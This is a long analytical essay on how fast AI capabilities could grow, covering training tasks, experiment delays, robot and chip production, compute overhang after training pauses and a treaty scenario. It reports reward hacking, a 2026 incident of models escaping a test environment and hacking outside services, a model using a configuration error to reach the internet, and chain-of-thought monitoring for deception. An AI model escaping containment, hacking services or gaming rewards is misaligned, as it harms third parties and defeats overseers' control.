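Most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. A budget of $1 billion spent entirely on tasks would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them. Mechanize, which builds training environments, estimates that training on one task takes about $2,400 of compute, so using them all would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion. Buying a bad task to save money is therefore wasteful, because the compute spent on it costs more than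 a good task would have.

Quality control seems to limit the supply more than money does. The people Barber and Denain interviewed found it easier to recruit experts than to manage them and check their work. They worried most about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution.

A set of training tasks also becomes less useful as models improve. A model learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so it learns nothing from a task that it always or never solves. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. At 2 percent, 64 attempts have about a 73 percent chance of including at least one success. Once the rate reaches around 70 percent, a developer might drop the task. Developers could keep very hard tasks for a future model, but they can't be sure that a task is possible until someone solves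 it.

The supply of good tasks will therefore probably grow steadily, unless AI learns to write and check them itself. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post on recursive self-improvement (RSI), or AI systems improving AI systems, expects AI to learn this soon but argues that learning would still be slow compared with thinking. A model that reasons 100 times faster than a person would gain deep new skills only when its developer trained the next version, which takes weeks to months.

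### Waiting for results

A computer can test a short program in seconds and can often check a formal proof about as quickly, but a chemist may wait weeks to learn whether a new compound is stable. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay sceptical of sudden takeoffs, suggests that current AI is strongest where feedback is plentiful and easy to interpret.

The delay adds up when each round of training builds on the last. If a model needs 1,000 rounds, scoring that takes ten seconds per round adds less than three hours in total, while scoring that takes three weeks per round adds about 58 years. More laboratories could score more attempts in each round, but they couldn't shorten the rounds.

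Developers can avoid some of this delay by using records of past experiments, which accumulate. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that astronomical and other scientific data had not yet proved useful for training language models. There may be an overhang of such data, but nobody knows how large it is.

Waiting also limits how much fast thinking can speed up a research project. Take a project that lasts 100 days, with 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for results. An AI that thinks 100 times faster needs only half a day for the thinking, but the project still takes 50.5 days. It is only about twice as fast. The general formula is:

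speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Here w is the share of the original time spent waiting, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes.

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |

The formula assumes the AI runs the same experiments in the same order. A better researcher might need only half as many, which would cut the project to 25.5 days. If the 50 days of waiting came from ten five-day experiments, an AI with ten times the equipment might run them all at once and finish in 5.5 days. That works only if no experiment depends on another's result, and Shulman and Sandberg suspected many do. An automated laboratory could supply the extra equipment and work through the night, but it can't make cells divide faster.

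Shortening the wait for results can suddenly speed up research if an AI can already think fast, because the wait had left much of that speed unused, like surplus hardware. Suppose someone builds a simulation that gives reliable results in one day instead of 50. The project then shrinks from 100 days to 51 for human researchers and from 50.5 days to 1.5 for the fast AI, which now finishes about 34 times as fast as before.

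Delays slow self-improvement in the same way. In the earlier example based on Burtsev's model, a gain doubles every three months, or eight times in two years. If each cycle included two years to build a chip factory, the gain would double only once.

### Robots that already exist

To do physical work without human help, an AI needs machines that it can control. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many robots the world makes:

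| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The six-month figure for humanoids is probably a poor guide to the future. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, because current ones do little useful work.

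In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much robots are limited by their bodies. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks poor software is probably a bigger problem than poor bodies. If she is right, an AI good enough to control today's robots could use the many that have already been built. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, thinks the bodies also fall far short, especially in touch, reliability and repair costs.

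The history of remote control supports Cotra's view. It shows that fairly simple machines can do skilled work when they have a competent controller. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people have handled radioactive material through mechanical arms since the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery at a distance.

The surplus of humanoids would be small at first. Denain and Rivière expect production to reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, and adding up output until then gives a total of about 200,000 robots. That would be three or four for each of the 58,000 AI copies that the cluster in the earlier example could hold, but very few compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

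Whether the surplus keeps growing depends on who buys the robots. Companies have little reason to buy millions of humanoids that can't do much, and robots wear out in storage or become obsolete. Some commenters on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* expect investors to pay for mass production early, as they did with data centres. The post's writer replies that data centres also existed before ChatGPT, but spending on them didn't reach a trillion dollars a year until some years after they became clearly profitable.

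People and companies already buy drones, cars and factory arms, so the number of these machines rises even if AI doesn't improve. The later a capable AI arrives, the more of them it could use. Its reach would increase suddenly when it learned to control them, and would then grow only as fast as factories could build more.

### How fast robot production could grow

If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and orders surged, robot production still couldn't rise far above its old trend in the first months. Even with unlimited money, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months.

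China would probably expand first. CSIS's *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild* reports that China's share of new industrial robots rose from about 20 percent to more than half in a decade.

The scarcest parts for humanoid robots are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast but weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Factories worldwide make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid needs about six. Existing factories could therefore supply enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any.

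Sensors could run short too. In *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, McKinsey expects force and touch sensors to be a problem because the electric-car industry doesn't already mass-produce them as it does motors and bearings. But Denain and Rivière estimate that the supply of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids, so reducers would run out first.

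Past surges in demand give some idea of how fast production can grow. American fighter-plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and government money. Based on such cases and the supply of parts, Denain and Rivière think that worldwide production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

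Those estimates assume people run the factories. Growth could become much faster if robots built robots. Forethought argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, as long as there are enough raw materials, so production can keep doubling without any new inventions. In one of its scenarios, construction delays keep AI progress close to its 2020–2024 pace at first, but the doubling time eventually falls to a few months or less.

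Binder estimates the speed of such growth from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today the economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, since extra factories would have no workers. If machines did all the work, the economy could put its output into more machines, factories and power plants instead. Physical output could then double in roughly a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take about 20 months.

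Reaching that pace would take years. In the same analysis, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and two more to double again. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* allows three to five years for industry to convert to making robots before yearly doubling begins. Over ten years, yearly doubling would multiply output about a thousandfold, while doubling every two years would multiply it only 32-fold. These estimates also assume that AI can already do the work.

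### The case for slow physical growth

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human physical abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots in use. Six years before the interview, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving taxis also work, but the company needs years to build up its fleet.

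If production reached 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after the surge in demand, and then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million after six or seven years. That is faster than Lee expects, but the calculation starts with a robot that is ready for mass production. Lee thinks that much of the time would go into making the robots reliable, which strongly affects how many are working at any moment:

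robots in use = yearly production × years that each robot lasts

Producing 10 million robots a year would sustain a fleet of 50 million if each robot lasted five years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasted only a week.

Unwritten know-how may slow progress further. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, other people might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies could profit by training AI on such knowledge, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She may be right, but trial and error in a factory takes time, however fast the AI thinks.

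The two sides also differ on what happens if AI can't do a few of the tasks. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that when AI has automated 95 percent of a process, the remaining 5 percent can limit its speed. Binder is less worried, because if people must still do one task in 20, workers replaced by machines elsewhere can do it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. Lee points out that such tasks are scattered around the world, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone in Chile. Moving and training people takes time, so the 20-fold figure looks more like an upper limit than a forecast.

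Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI could maintain and expand itself without any human labour, while Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within 20 years. An AI could have large effects well before then. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society a decade or more before robots can replace people, by using cameras and earpieces to direct willing people. Human workers would then be the largest source of spare physical capacity available to it.

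### Memory, packaging and power

Chip production depends on physical supplies, and in 2025 the scarcest were memory and packaging. For 2026 and 2027, participants in the discussion of *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* cite a shortage of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where TSMC makes most advanced chips. The post itself predicts that the next limit will be the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, because newer chips need more passes through them.

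A commenter objects that TSMC will avoid repeating its mistake, and that Google and China are developing competing chips. But Google only designs its chips, and Cotra says that TSMC, which makes them, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. If she is right, the tightest limit has moved from packaging to making the processors themselves.

Power is slower to expand than most other inputs. A large data centre takes about two years to build, and its chips can't run until it has a power supply and a grid connection. Even in the investment boom that Binder models, doubling electricity generation takes four years, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital.

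These shortages probably won't leave a large stock of idle compute. Unused capacity at packaging lines and power stations can't be saved for later. Companies can store finished chips, but performance per dollar rises by about 49 percent a year, so a company that waited a year to buy would pay about a third less for the same performance. When a delayed grid connection is ready, all the chips at that site can start at once, but one site is a small part of the world's total compute.

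Construction times also smooth the growth of compute. If every company doubled its orders for data centres today, little of the extra capacity would be ready for about two years, and the sites would then open one by one. If total compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, in line with recent chip sales, it rises by about 26 percent in three months.

A better method can take effect much sooner because the chips are already installed. Training a new model takes about three months, and Forethought notes that fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. A method that is ten times as efficient raises effective compute tenfold by itself in those three months, as long as it suits the memory and networks the chips already have.

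*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* predicts that compute growth will slow sharply around 2032, when companies start retiring old chips almost as fast as they add new ones. Despite its title, the post gives a 50 percent chance that takeoff happens before then, and says that existing compute may already be enough for it.

The more compute is available when a takeoff starts, the less construction would slow it. In a scenario from Burtsev, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and it would take about 12 years to improve methods enough to get from one to the other. Available compute grows at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year. If there is eight times as much as human-level AI needs when it arrives, the infrastructure is ready for superintelligence in about ten years and causes no delay. If there is only twice as much, the infrastructure takes nearly 16 years,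 and construction delays superintelligence. The growth rate is an assumption and is low by recent standards. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the infrastructure would be ready in a little over four years, even with only twice as much compute at the start.

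## What a pause in one input does when the others keep growing

Policy could also create a large reserve of compute before a takeoff. If governments or companies stopped large training runs for a few years while chip factories kept working, the first run after the pause could be much bigger than the last one before it. Some opponents of a pause argue that this compute overhang would make later progress dangerously fast. How much compute would build up depends on what the pause stops, how long it lasts, and whether anyone keeps buying chips in the meantime.

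### Four kinds of pause

| What stops | What keeps growing | What accumulates | Likely change when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips, and most work on methods | Compute available for a large run, and methods that nobody has tried at full size | Fast, because the chips are already running |
| Growth in the stock of AI chips | Methods | Little, because most better methods work at once on existing chips | Slow, because factories and data centres take years to build |
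| Training runs, chips and methods | Nothing specific to AI | Very little | Progress restarts near its old level, perhaps slowly if staff have left |
| Training runs, chips and methods | Data, robots and safety research | Machines and records that a later AI could use, and knowledge of how to test and control it | Abilities restart near their old level, but AI can do more with them |

If the stock of chips stopped growing, AI would still get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, of which better methods account for about a factor of three. If methods kept improving at that rate for two years, the same chips could run nine times as many copies of a model of fixed ability. Companies would use most of these improvements as they came, so few would be left to apply when the freeze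 ended. The exception is methods that help mainly at larger scale, as the transformer did. Several of these could go unused during a freeze, and the first new chips would then add more capability than usual.

If everything except data, robots and safety research stopped for two years, those three would advance unevenly. Web text grows only about 3 percent a year, so it would increase by about 6 percent. Drone production would rise by about two-thirds if it kept growing at its recent pace. Safety research doesn't make AI more capable, so it isn't an overhang in the usual sense, though good tests might persuade people to release a new system sooner. Researchers would also have only the old models to study, and people disagree about how much they can learn from those about more powerful ones.

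Most of the argument about overhangs concerns a pause in large training runs alone, because that is where compute could pile up.

### Two years without larger training runs

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the trends behind that growth continued through a two-year pause in larger runs, a company could start its next run with about 5 × 5 = 25 times as much compute as its last. This assumes companies would keep raising their spending on training hardware about 3.5-fold a year, even while they couldn't use the hardware for larger runs.

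Suppose instead that budgets stay flat and only the chips improve. Epoch AI puts the gain in performance per dollar at 49 percent a year, which gives a factor of 1.49 × 1.49, or about 2.2, after two years. To compare the two results, it helps to ask how long the old growth would have taken to deliver each one:

years of growth at the old rate = log(factor) ÷ log(5)

A factor of 25 is two years of growth, while a factor of 2.2 is half a year. Across the 90 percent interval for chip improvement, 36 to 66 percent a year, the half-year figure ranges only from about 0.4 to 0.6 years. Two other growth rates fall in between.

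| What continues during the pause | Growth per year | Compute after two years | Years of growth at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All growth in the largest training runs | 5 | 25 times | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's total compute, at its pace from 2023 to 2025 | about 4.1 | 17 times | 1.8 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 | 6.3 times | 1.1 |
| Performance per dollar only | 1.49 | 2.2 times | 0.5 |

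The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates that the company's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later. OpenAI could grow that fast partly because it was taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects the leading companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then follow total chip production more closely. The 2.5-fold figure for chips measures sales, and the installed total grows at the same rate only if sales keep rising that fast for some time.

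The timing of a pause also matters, because chips improve in spurts. Buyers in 2024 got 23 percent more performance per dollar than buyers in 2023, and buyers in 2025 got 91 percent more than buyers in 2024. Over those two years, performance per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.3, close to the long-run average. During a one-year pause, it could have risen by less than a quarter or nearly doubled, depending on the year.

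Better methods would increase all of these factors if research continued. If methods tripled in efficiency each year, they would contribute a factor of nine over two years. Effective compute would then be about 20 times higher after two years, even with flat budgets. Ordinary progress would have raised it 225-fold in the same time, so the first run after the pause would bring about 1.1 years' worth of ordinary progress.

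Even the 25-fold increase would only return training compute to its old trend line, so it wouldn't be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' formula. People would still see two years of growth arrive within the few months a training run takes.

### Back to the old curve, or on from the old level

These factors show how much compute a company could use, but not how good the resulting model would be. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) describes two simplified models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve that keeps rising during the pause, and companies return to it once they can train again. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. If half the lost progress were recovered, a two-year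 pause would leave AI one year behind.

A leading company that pauses alone loses a month of lead for every month it pauses if it can only resume growing from its old level. If it can return to the curve it would have followed without the pause, it regains its lead soon after restarting.

Stein-Perlman suggests thinking about the choice between the models by asking how much worse than GPT-4 the result would have been if someone had carried out a training run of the same size in 2018, about five years early. The same question applies if a company tried a run of 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times the compute behind Grok 4, well ahead of schedule. If the early system would be nearly as good as one trained on schedule, compute is most of what matters and a company could catch up quickly after a pause. If it would be much worse, the missing years of work matter more.

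One reason to expect a worse model is that developers learn from each generation. A run of 10^28 FLOP would probably go better if the same team had finished one of 10^27 a year earlier. OpenAI's early mistake in balancing model size and data, for example, became obvious only as models grew. A company that jumped to 25 times the compute after a pause could make a similar mistake at a far greater scale, with no intermediate model to reveal it.

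AI progress also feeds back into itself in ways that a pause would interrupt:

- AI tools speed up research, including research on AI.
- Better models bring in revenue and attract investors, which pays for larger runs.
- Exciting results help companies to recruit researchers and keep them.
- People who use the models produce data that developers can train on.

Frightening abilities could instead slow progress by turning the public or governments against further development. Stein-Perlman expects the feedback to help progress on balance, which makes a full return to the old curve less likely. His argument is probably stronger now, because AI systems do much more of the work at the companies that build them than they did when he wrote.

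He doubts that a company could make up for the lost runs by moving its staff to work on methods, because people who scale up training runs can't easily switch to inventing new techniques, a lack of money wasn't what held back research on methods, and some improvements appear only at scale. Barnett's finding that many past innovations needed little compute counts partly against this view, since it suggests that work on methods would at least continue at a good pace under a cap.

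The effect of a pause also depends on whether it covers training or only release. A company that keeps training but releases nothing continues to learn how to build stronger models. The public sees only the old ones, so the eventual release could come as a large surprise.

All of this assumes that the pause ends suddenly. If a cap on training compute stays in place and nobody can evade it, the extra compute makes no difference to the largest runs. A cap can end suddenly if the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival country shows unexpected progress. Companies might also move abroad or hide their runs. A run above 10^26 FLOP would be harder to hide than one above 10^20, but any fixed threshold becomes harder to police as computing power spreads.

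For this reason Stein-Perlman prefers rules that don't end all at once, such as safety audits of large runs or a ceiling that rises gradually. A gradual ceiling can spread the catch-up over years. Suppose a two-year pause has left the largest runs 25 times smaller than their old trend predicted. If the ceiling then rises tenfold a year while the trend rises fivefold, the gap halves each year and closes after about 4.6 years. Without a ceiling, a company that already has the chips could close the gap in one run.

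### Whether chips would keep improving

The 25-fold figure depends on companies buying ever more chips during a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post drafted in August 2023, argues that they wouldn't, because a pause in large training runs would reduce demand for nearly everything that goes into them. Chip makers would invest less in new designs and factories, companies would spend less on research and on the tools for running large clusters, and fewer people would enter the field.

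According to the post, a sharp rise after a pause would be much less surprising if the pause held back only one input while all the others continued at full speed. But if every input slows, there is less to catch up with. Many improvements also depend on earlier ones, so catching up could take nearly as long as making the same progress without a pause. The post cites the chip shortage of the time as evidence that chip production would slow too. Chip makers had expanded cautiously even during a boom, and they would presumably be more cautious if their largest customers stopped training bigger models.

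A commenter replied that the shortage supported the opposite conclusion, citing Nvidia's 4090 graphics card, which was about four times as good at running models as the 3090. If a three-year pause brought three more such generations, the same money would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing power. Methods might also improve by a factor of 64, and companies might double their budgets each year, increasing spending eightfold. On these assumptions, the first run after the pause would be about 32,000 times larger in effective compute.

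The factor of 64 for chips is much too high. At the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI has since measured for AI chips, the factor over three years is 3.3. The estimate for methods is harder to fault because nobody knows the true rate. If methods improve threefold and budgets double each year, the combined factor is about 700. If methods instead improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, it is about 26,000, not far from the commenter's figure.

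By comparison, three years of ordinary growth would raise effective compute by a factor of about 3,400 at the lower rate of improvement in methods and 125,000 at the higher one. In both cases, the first run after the pause would contain roughly two and a half years of ordinary progress. Most of the catch-up depends on assuming that methods keep improving at full speed and that companies keep increasing their budgets, both of which the post disputes.

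Other commenters argued that a pause in the largest training runs would do little to slow chip development at first. Chip makers also sell to gamers, companies that run existing models and robot makers, so they would lose only part of their market. Firms have already committed money to new chip designs, so any cut in research would take a few years to show. Students would turn to other careers only if they expected a long pause, perhaps more than five years. One commenter thought a pause might even attract new investors, because the leading companies would stop pulling ahead and newcomers could prepare to compete with them when it ended.

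Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development and running its products. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research compute, as in 2024, a cap that stopped only those runs would free about 5 percent of the company's compute. A ban on all research and development would free about half. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so if the other four divide theirs as OpenAI does, stopping all research and development at the five would free less than a quarter of the world's total.

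These percentages may understate the effect of a pause on investment, because companies buy chips both for the models they run now and for those they expect to have in two years. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. It would have less reason to make such a commitment if it expected no better models for years, even if its existing products were in heavy use. During a long pause, chips would probably keep improving while purchases grew more slowly. That would put the two-year factor between 2.2 and 6.3, well short of 25. If companies were confident about when the pause would end, they might buy chips ahead of that date, which would raise the factor.

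The type of pause matters at least as much as these estimates. One commenter on the post agreed that a complete halt to AI research would leave only better hardware behind, but thought that halting only the largest models while all other research continued would still produce about 90 percent of the overhang. That figure is a guess and seems high if hardware purchases slow down, but the partial halt would produce more overhang than the complete one, since everything else could continue to improve.

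### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company then stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved its isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued throughout.

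A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and covered reinforcement learning and OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models.

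Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, up from $96.2 billion in the previous quarter, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. The quarter included the whole September pause and at least part of the summer one, so the growth is some evidence that demand for chips does not depend closely on frontier training.

Quarterly revenue mostly reflects orders that customers placed earlier, so Nvidia's plans for future supply are more informative. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the company's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity were $119 billion, $279 billion and $390 billion at the end of three successive quarters. Most of the latest increase came from multi-year agreements for memory. Nvidia expects to fulfil $203 billion of this $390 billion in the financial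 year that starts in early 2027. This supports the commenters who expected existing plans to keep chip production going for some time after a pause began.

OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training is much weaker evidence about a pause of several years. Nvidia's customers had no reason to cancel orders over such a short, partial pause, especially as OpenAI was still running its products and intended to restart. OpenAI's rivals were also free to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had insisted only days before OpenAI's August announcement that its own safety measures were good enough and that it didn't need to slow down.

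The pauses were also too short to show whether progress catches up afterwards. At fivefold growth a year, training compute grows by about 6 percent in two weeks and 5 percent in 11 days. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, so the two pauses together correspond to about one point. GPT-6 Astra scored four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody could tell from the next model's score whether OpenAI had made up the lost time.

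### The search for catch-up growth in other technologies

AI has had no long pause to study, so Jeffrey Heninger looked for similar events in other technologies. He answers "No" in the opening summary of AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*

Heninger searched several hundred graphs from two collections of historical data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track the cost and output of a technology over time. The other collection is a set of 21 case studies from AI Impacts' research on discontinuities. He looked for a clear upward trend that stopped for a while and then rose very fast until it met the old trend line. When he found one, he checked whether the pause had a cause outside the technology, such as a war or a law, and whether the later growth came from an input that had improved during the pause. He also considered technologies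 that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and apart from a new record in 1947, there was little more until 1963. Engines for military aircraft kept improving, and after 1958 private buyers could get jet engines more easily. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend, and another long pause followed. Few people were trying to break the record, and Heninger suggests that someone might have built a jet car earlier if the record had mattered more.

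Optical cables are a closer match, since their performance stalled and then returned to its old trend. But the delay came from the technology itself, because engineers needed three separate changes to make the fourth generation of cables work, while most earlier generations had needed only one. That resembles an AI method that needs several missing ideas, and is weak evidence about what happens after a legal ban. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth as engineers exhausted one design and moved to another.

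During Prohibition, the United States banned alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, then fully reversed the ban. Meanwhile, manufacturing in general improved and other countries kept producing alcohol. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices from before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Nuclear power is an example of what people expect when restrictions on an industry end. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules could make reactors about ten times cheaper, which would return them to their 1960s cost. They don't predict the millionfold drop it would take to reach where the earlier trend would have led by now.

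Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of examples. First, restrictions rarely disappear completely. For example, in 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced it a year later. Second, a ban scares off investors and talented people, who may not return when it ends. The third explanation is the demand objection again. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too.

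The evidence on how long restrictions last is mixed. Heninger cites a study by Zach Freitas-Groff of policies that narrowly won or lost state referendums. The chance that such a policy stays in effect falls to about 40 percent over a few decades and then levels off, so a large minority of these policies become more or less permanent.

Readers of the article proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Conference limited battleship construction, and the treaty system broke down in 1936. Aircraft improved greatly in the meantime. One commenter calculated that US carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War, counting each small escort carrier as 30 percent of a full-sized one. The commenter compared this to a pause in AI during which chips and supporting software improve, followed by an all-out effort.

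Heninger examined data on the total tonnage of several navies, which seemed to show catch-up growth for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. After consulting a naval-history blogger, he decided not to trust the data, which mixed warships with auxiliary ships and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The blogger also pointed out that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. It would not have had 30 large carriers in 1945 with neither the treaties nor the war. A navy's size depends mostly on how threatened a country feels, so it is a poor test of whether technology catches up after a restriction.

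A reader of the AI Impacts blog raised a more general weakness of the survey. In many technologies the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, so when that research stops, no other input keeps improving that could produce a jump later. AI may be different if its bottleneck is compute, which could keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. The survey also lists only a handful of technologies that a war or a law held back, so its several hundred graphs provide fewer tests of whether a pause leads to a later jump than their number suggests.

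The land speed record supports this objection to some extent. Jet engines improved during the pause because air forces and airlines wanted them, and record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market. The land speed record is also the only case in which fast growth followed the pause. AI chips don't have such an independent market. As Heninger notes, AI is one of the main uses of graphics processors and the only use of Google's TPU chips. But a cap on large training runs would leave most of that market in place, because companies would still need chips for existing products and smaller experiments.

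Heninger concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than catch up, though he still considers an overhang plausible. He was considering a five-year worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities, which would probably drive away more investors and researchers than a cap on the largest training runs. His conclusion is therefore less reassuring about a cap that lets the rest of the industry grow.

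## Choosing which input to hold back: chips or methods

A ban on all AI progress would leave little to catch up on afterwards, but while it lasted researchers could study only today's models. Several plans from 2026 would instead let one input keep growing, so that AI could still improve under supervision. Shulman and Sandberg's argument suggests that a jump is more likely when methods arrive last, so the choice of input matters. Yet one of the most detailed plans would hold back methods while the supply of chips grows.

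### Plan A: more chips, few new methods

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. The authors give anything like it a 5 to 20 percent chance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo.

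Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains its main steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. Nearly all chips go to licensed data centres that both countries can inspect. AI companies keep training models there, up to a capability limit that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the limit once it reaches about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on how to make more powerful AI safe.

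Most of the permitted progress comes from more compute. Companies can still look for better methods, but they must publish what they find, and an international body decides which methods are too dangerous to use.

The main reason to hold back methods rather than chips is that more chips may allow safer kinds of AI. Today's reasoning models work through problems largely in words, called a chain of thought, which people or other AIs can check for signs of deception. A model might reason more efficiently by passing long lists of numbers from one step to the next, which researchers call "neuralese", but nobody could read that reasoning. With enough compute, a developer can reach the same ability with a larger model that reasons in words.

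If reasoning in words takes ten times as much compute, 17 months of growth would cover the difference, because compute in the plan grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s. The benefit of reasoning in words lasts only as long as the words reflect what drives the model's behaviour.

Chips are also easier to control than ideas. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project could use any published method, but it would have few chips to run it on. The group calculates that a project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

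The plan would not stop both inputs, on the view that going too slowly is also dangerous. Agreements between rivals tend to fail eventually. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after three years of suspension. Meanwhile, a hidden project would keep working, and ordinary technical progress would bring dangerous AI within reach of smaller computers. The plan therefore aims for as much safety research as possible in about a decade, which requires AI good enough to do much of it.

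### What happens if the agreement breaks down

Each year of chip growth makes it more dangerous for the agreement to fail. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the extra compute to flammable structures that people build in their city while they hold back a fire outside it. If the fire gets in, it spreads much faster than it would have at the start.

Davidson takes the growth rates from the plan's supporting documents. From 2030, compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Three years of this add 2.1 orders of magnitude, so there is roughly 100 times as much compute by the start of 2033. One more year at that rate and six years at about 0.2 orders of magnitude add another 1.9, or nearly 100 times again, by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

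speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold rises in compute)

Two tenfold rises give 5², or 25. Four give 5⁴, or 625, which Davidson rounds to 600.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries and uses a weaker relation, in which the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. Research is therefore 10 times faster with 100 times the compute, and 100 times faster with 10,000 times the compute. The table applies both relations to an explosion that would have taken a year with the compute available in 2030.

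| Breakdown in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up at 5 times per tenfold rise | Length of the explosion | Speed-up with the square root | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 | 15 days | 10 | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 | 14 hours | 100 | 3.7 days |

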